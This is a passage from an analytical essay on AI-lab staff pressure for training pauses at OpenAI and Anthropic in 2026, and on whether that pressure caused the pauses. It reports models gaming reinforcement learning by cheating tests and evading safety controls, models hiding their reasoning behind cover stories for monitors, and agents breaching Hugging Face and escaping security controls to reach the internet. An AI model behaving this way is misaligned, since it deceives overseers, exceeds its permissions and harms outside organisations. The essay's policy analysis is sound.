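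The letter showed worried employees that others shared their concerns. Schulman said he signed partly because it helped "establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, and Timur Kuran's account of hidden opinions suggests why that could matter. But the signatories addressed their request to the government, so no employer could be said to have failed to meet it. Staff who wanted their own company to stop training would have to make that demand separately.

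### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his public explanation that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

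Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, yet he stayed in his job. Earlier that year, he had also accepted the removal of Anthropic's promise to pause. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch, the DeepMind researcher who had been ashamed of Google's Pentagon contract, wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all".

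Isaac and Conger's New York Times article *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* reports part of the reaction inside Anthropic. It quotes a group chat in which one employee wrote of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying." A colleague thought it was good that Coxon had taken the chat public.

A longer version of their report, in The Irish Times, draws on a dozen employees at several companies. They described organising through office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Six said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Nine said staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had already gathered in July to discuss what to do after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

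These employees knew one another's views, and some took a similar demand to leadership. That is better evidence of a refusing faction than a series of resignations would be. But the report doesn't establish how many people made the demand, whether they made it together or what they would do if executives refused. Two people said some workers joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed.

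Coxon's departure was not a bargaining move either, as far as the public record shows, and he didn't describe a condition that Anthropic could have met to keep him. He told an interviewer that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had increased his worry, that the change was mostly gradual and emotional, and that "eventually it kind of snapped".

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after he resigned. It had begun as a side project to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety ...". Mishkin acknowledged that people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

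That is the language of organised bargaining, but holding a company to its existing commitments is different from refusing commitments that are too weak. In the announcement, as The New York Times reported it, Mishkin asked members to think about their leverage, but not to pledge anything or name a decision over which they would stop work. The newspaper reported no action by the Coalition, which had been public for only a few days.

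### The reported split over training

Axios published the fullest account of the disagreement on 24 November. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside both companies. They told her that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

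Her sources blamed two problems in particular. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety controls. The most advanced models had also begun to hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then fail.

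Employees disagreed about the remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem. Others weren't convinced and said the companies should stop training new models entirely. Some people favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies and giving outsiders access only through particular products, such as those for science and mathematics.

Anthropic had already kept one model internal, though it described this as normal research practice. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had no plans to release a model it called Model 2. Staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and tasks that AI agents carry out on their own. Keeping such a model internal protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it would do little to reassure someone who fears losing control of AI, because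 the company can still use the model to build a stronger one.

An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility began in training and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when it was costly. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company said in these replies that it would stop training new models.

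The story drew on two dozen sources, which is a lot for a report on internal arguments, and public statements by Hubinger, Steele and Coxon support its account of the mood. It is much weaker evidence of how many people wanted training to stop. By Trask's figures, the two companies had about 16,000 employees combined, and some of Mills's sources worked at neither. Words such as "many" and "some" could mean ten people or a thousand. People who talk to reporters may also be more alarmed than their colleagues, or more frustrated with executives. Several employees told Axios that executives were out of touch with the danger, but the unnamed researcher's quoted warning didn't include a call to halt training.

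Some people at these companies belonged to none of these groups. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) mentions an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Others strongly dispute this, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. A worker who welcomes such a handover has little reason to support a pause.

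### What the companies stopped

OpenAI slowed down first, delaying its next flagship model, Astra, in August. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might have reached the highest level of cybersecurity danger under the company's Preparedness Framework. Axios reported the same day, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks.

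Anthropic saw no need to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had published a 186-page report four days earlier, and had said it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards.

In September OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

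At Anthropic, Amodei published the first of two essays on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, governments to help companies coordinate, and the United States to seek agreements with rivals such as China. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). Hubinger publicly agreed with him the same day.

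In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, because it had decided that it needed better security and alignment first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

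He also announced an experimental waiting period. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

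OpenAI's leaders proposed limits for the whole industry. On 22 November Pachocki called for "common limits" on AI development, which companies would exceed only as they learned to understand how their models behave. Sam Altman praised the proposal and hoped the field would agree on it. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limiting how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with companies revising the limits over time.

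According to the press reports, in September some staff demanded a pause until proper safeguards were in place, and in November some demanded that the companies stop training new models entirely.

| Step | Did it stop training? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | Some of it, for two weeks |
| OpenAI's pause in September | Yes, for its most powerful models, until it was confident in new safeguards |
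| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
| Common limits proposed by OpenAI's leaders | Not unless companies adopt them |
| Anthropic's delay | It postponed the first stage of one future model by at least six weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No, it delays a finished model's use in some research |

OpenAI's September pause came closest to the first demand, because restarting depended on safeguards instead of a date. Anthropic's delay is similar in form, since Amodei set a minimum length but no fixed end. Each company judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, so a refuser would still need to trust the executives she is trying to restrain. No company agreed to stop training new models altogether. The waiting period, the evaluators and the proposed limits are incremental commitments, though some could become much stricter if governments made them law.

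### Did staff pressure cause the pauses?

Coxon's resignation and the appeals that followed it can't have caused OpenAI's August slowdown, because they came three weeks later. Staff had been meeting since July. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Axios quoted Dan Shipper, an outsider who runs the software company Every, as saying there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. But the Hugging Face breach could have alarmed the researchers and the executives separately, without either group persuading the other.

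Earlier events suggest the breach mattered more than the staff did. OpenAI's executives reportedly rebuffed the two employees who warned them about poor monitoring, but the executives acted after one of the company's own tests damaged another business. The September pause also came directly after a security failure.

Researchers may have had more influence over GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halted release to safety concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. But this could only mean that the staff who tested the model reported that it did things nobody had authorised. Executives who listened to them were using the information they employ researchers to provide. Schoppa expected protest to work partly by providing such information, which requires no threat to resign.

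Amodei's first essay came so soon after Coxon's resignation that the two may well be connected. The resignation could have persuaded him to publish that week or to use stronger words. But he had already signed the July letter, so his ideas can't all have come from the resignation. Altman told employees that same week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. His offer resembled the conditional pledge, but applied to companies instead of employees, and he would not have to act on it until others agreed.

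Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by an incident, because Amodei explicitly ruled one out. The dates also allow for staff influence. In August the company said it didn't need to pause, and in September employees urged executives to pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, cites the prospectus of 26 October, in which Anthropic told investors it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it against theft. The Axios report of 24 November came too late to have caused that decision. However, the August statement doesn't prove that leadership changed its mind, because it concerned models Anthropic already had, while the delay applied to one it had yet to train.

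Anthropic was also preparing for its stock market listing on 19 November. A company about to list has good reason to keep releasing products, and some of Anthropic's investors reportedly wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings. Such a company has equally good reason to protect its most valuable model from theft, or to look responsible. Anthropic named existential risk to humanity in its prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, so investors could not later complain that it had hidden the danger.

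The share price doesn't settle the matter. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, records a 15.9% rise on the day of the second essay. But the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares. Investors could also have read about the delay five weeks earlier. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. If a planned listing were the main cause of the pauses, OpenAI should have had less reason to slow down, yet it paused first.

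Government pressure explains less of Anthropic's decision. President Trump opposed slowing the industry, and the White House Accord that six companies signed on 29 September contained only voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Democrats, however, wanted stricter rules and were about to gain power in Congress, which gave AI companies a reason to show restraint before any new laws. But much of the public pressure came after Anthropic had made its decision. For example, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes a Democratic congressman who wanted Americans to hear from the employees in the Axios story.

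The harm a delay would do to Anthropic depended partly on its competitors. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of Amodei's essay, pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn, so Anthropic was at less risk of falling far behind it. He also thought Chinese companies were becoming less of a threat. But Google kept going, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic had also told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

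Staff can influence a company without protesting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few people do. His account fits the exit and voice game, in which leaders who need people make concessions to them before anyone complains. As an executive, though, Amodei has an interest in describing his company this way. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi also worries that candidates might praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic.

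Security failures are the best-supported cause of OpenAI's two training pauses. Staff influence is more plausible for Anthropic's delay, but the only evidence for it is that the appeals came before the delay. Dated internal records could test whether staff influenced the decision. If Anthropic's leaders approved the delay before 8 September, Coxon's resignation couldn't have caused it. If they approved it afterwards and discussed losing researchers, the case for staff pressure would be much stronger.

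### A slower pace or a stop

Amodei still argues that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't do so safely. Zvi objected that Amodei hadn't explained why he thought Anthropic could, or how it would find out if it couldn't. Staff who want a stop would instead have the company wait until it could show that training was safe.

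Dearnaley defended Amodei with a rough calculation, assuming about an 80% chance that things would go well if Anthropic developed advanced AI quickly and only a 60% chance if another company did. If Anthropic stopped and a rival carried on, the chance of disaster would double from 20% to 40%. Under those assumptions, it makes sense for Anthropic to ask everyone to slow down but refuse to stop alone. The numbers are only illustrative, though, and the calculation leaves out the older complaint that Anthropic makes its rivals hurry.

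Some outside critics think the United States should pause first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Dario's essay a step in the right direction but wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. A pause would buy time and show China that the Americans were serious. The two countries could then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

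Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which is far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei puts that lead at 6 to 12 months at most in the usual case, but he thinks careful choices can make the risks very small, and he emphasizes an international deal far less. A series of short delays may be enough if Amodei is right, but a six-week delay makes very little difference if Lifland is.

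In its review of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that rate, Anthropic would have to stop all progress for about 26 weeks a year to return to its earlier pace. A pause in pretraining alone would have to last longer, because other research can continue.

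Amodei wants the law to go further than Anthropic has gone alone. One of his proposals would bar companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capabilities unless their safety and security had improved to match. This resembles the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, except that it would also bind rivals. An employee who wanted the old promise back could support the proposal, but would have to keep working without that protection until Congress passed it.

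For now, outsiders can't easily check even the six-week delay. Tech Trenches noted that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. A reader of the essay wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover for speeding up. Employees can see when pretraining resumes, and some will know whether security and alignment have improved by then, but they would have to be willing to tell outsiders.
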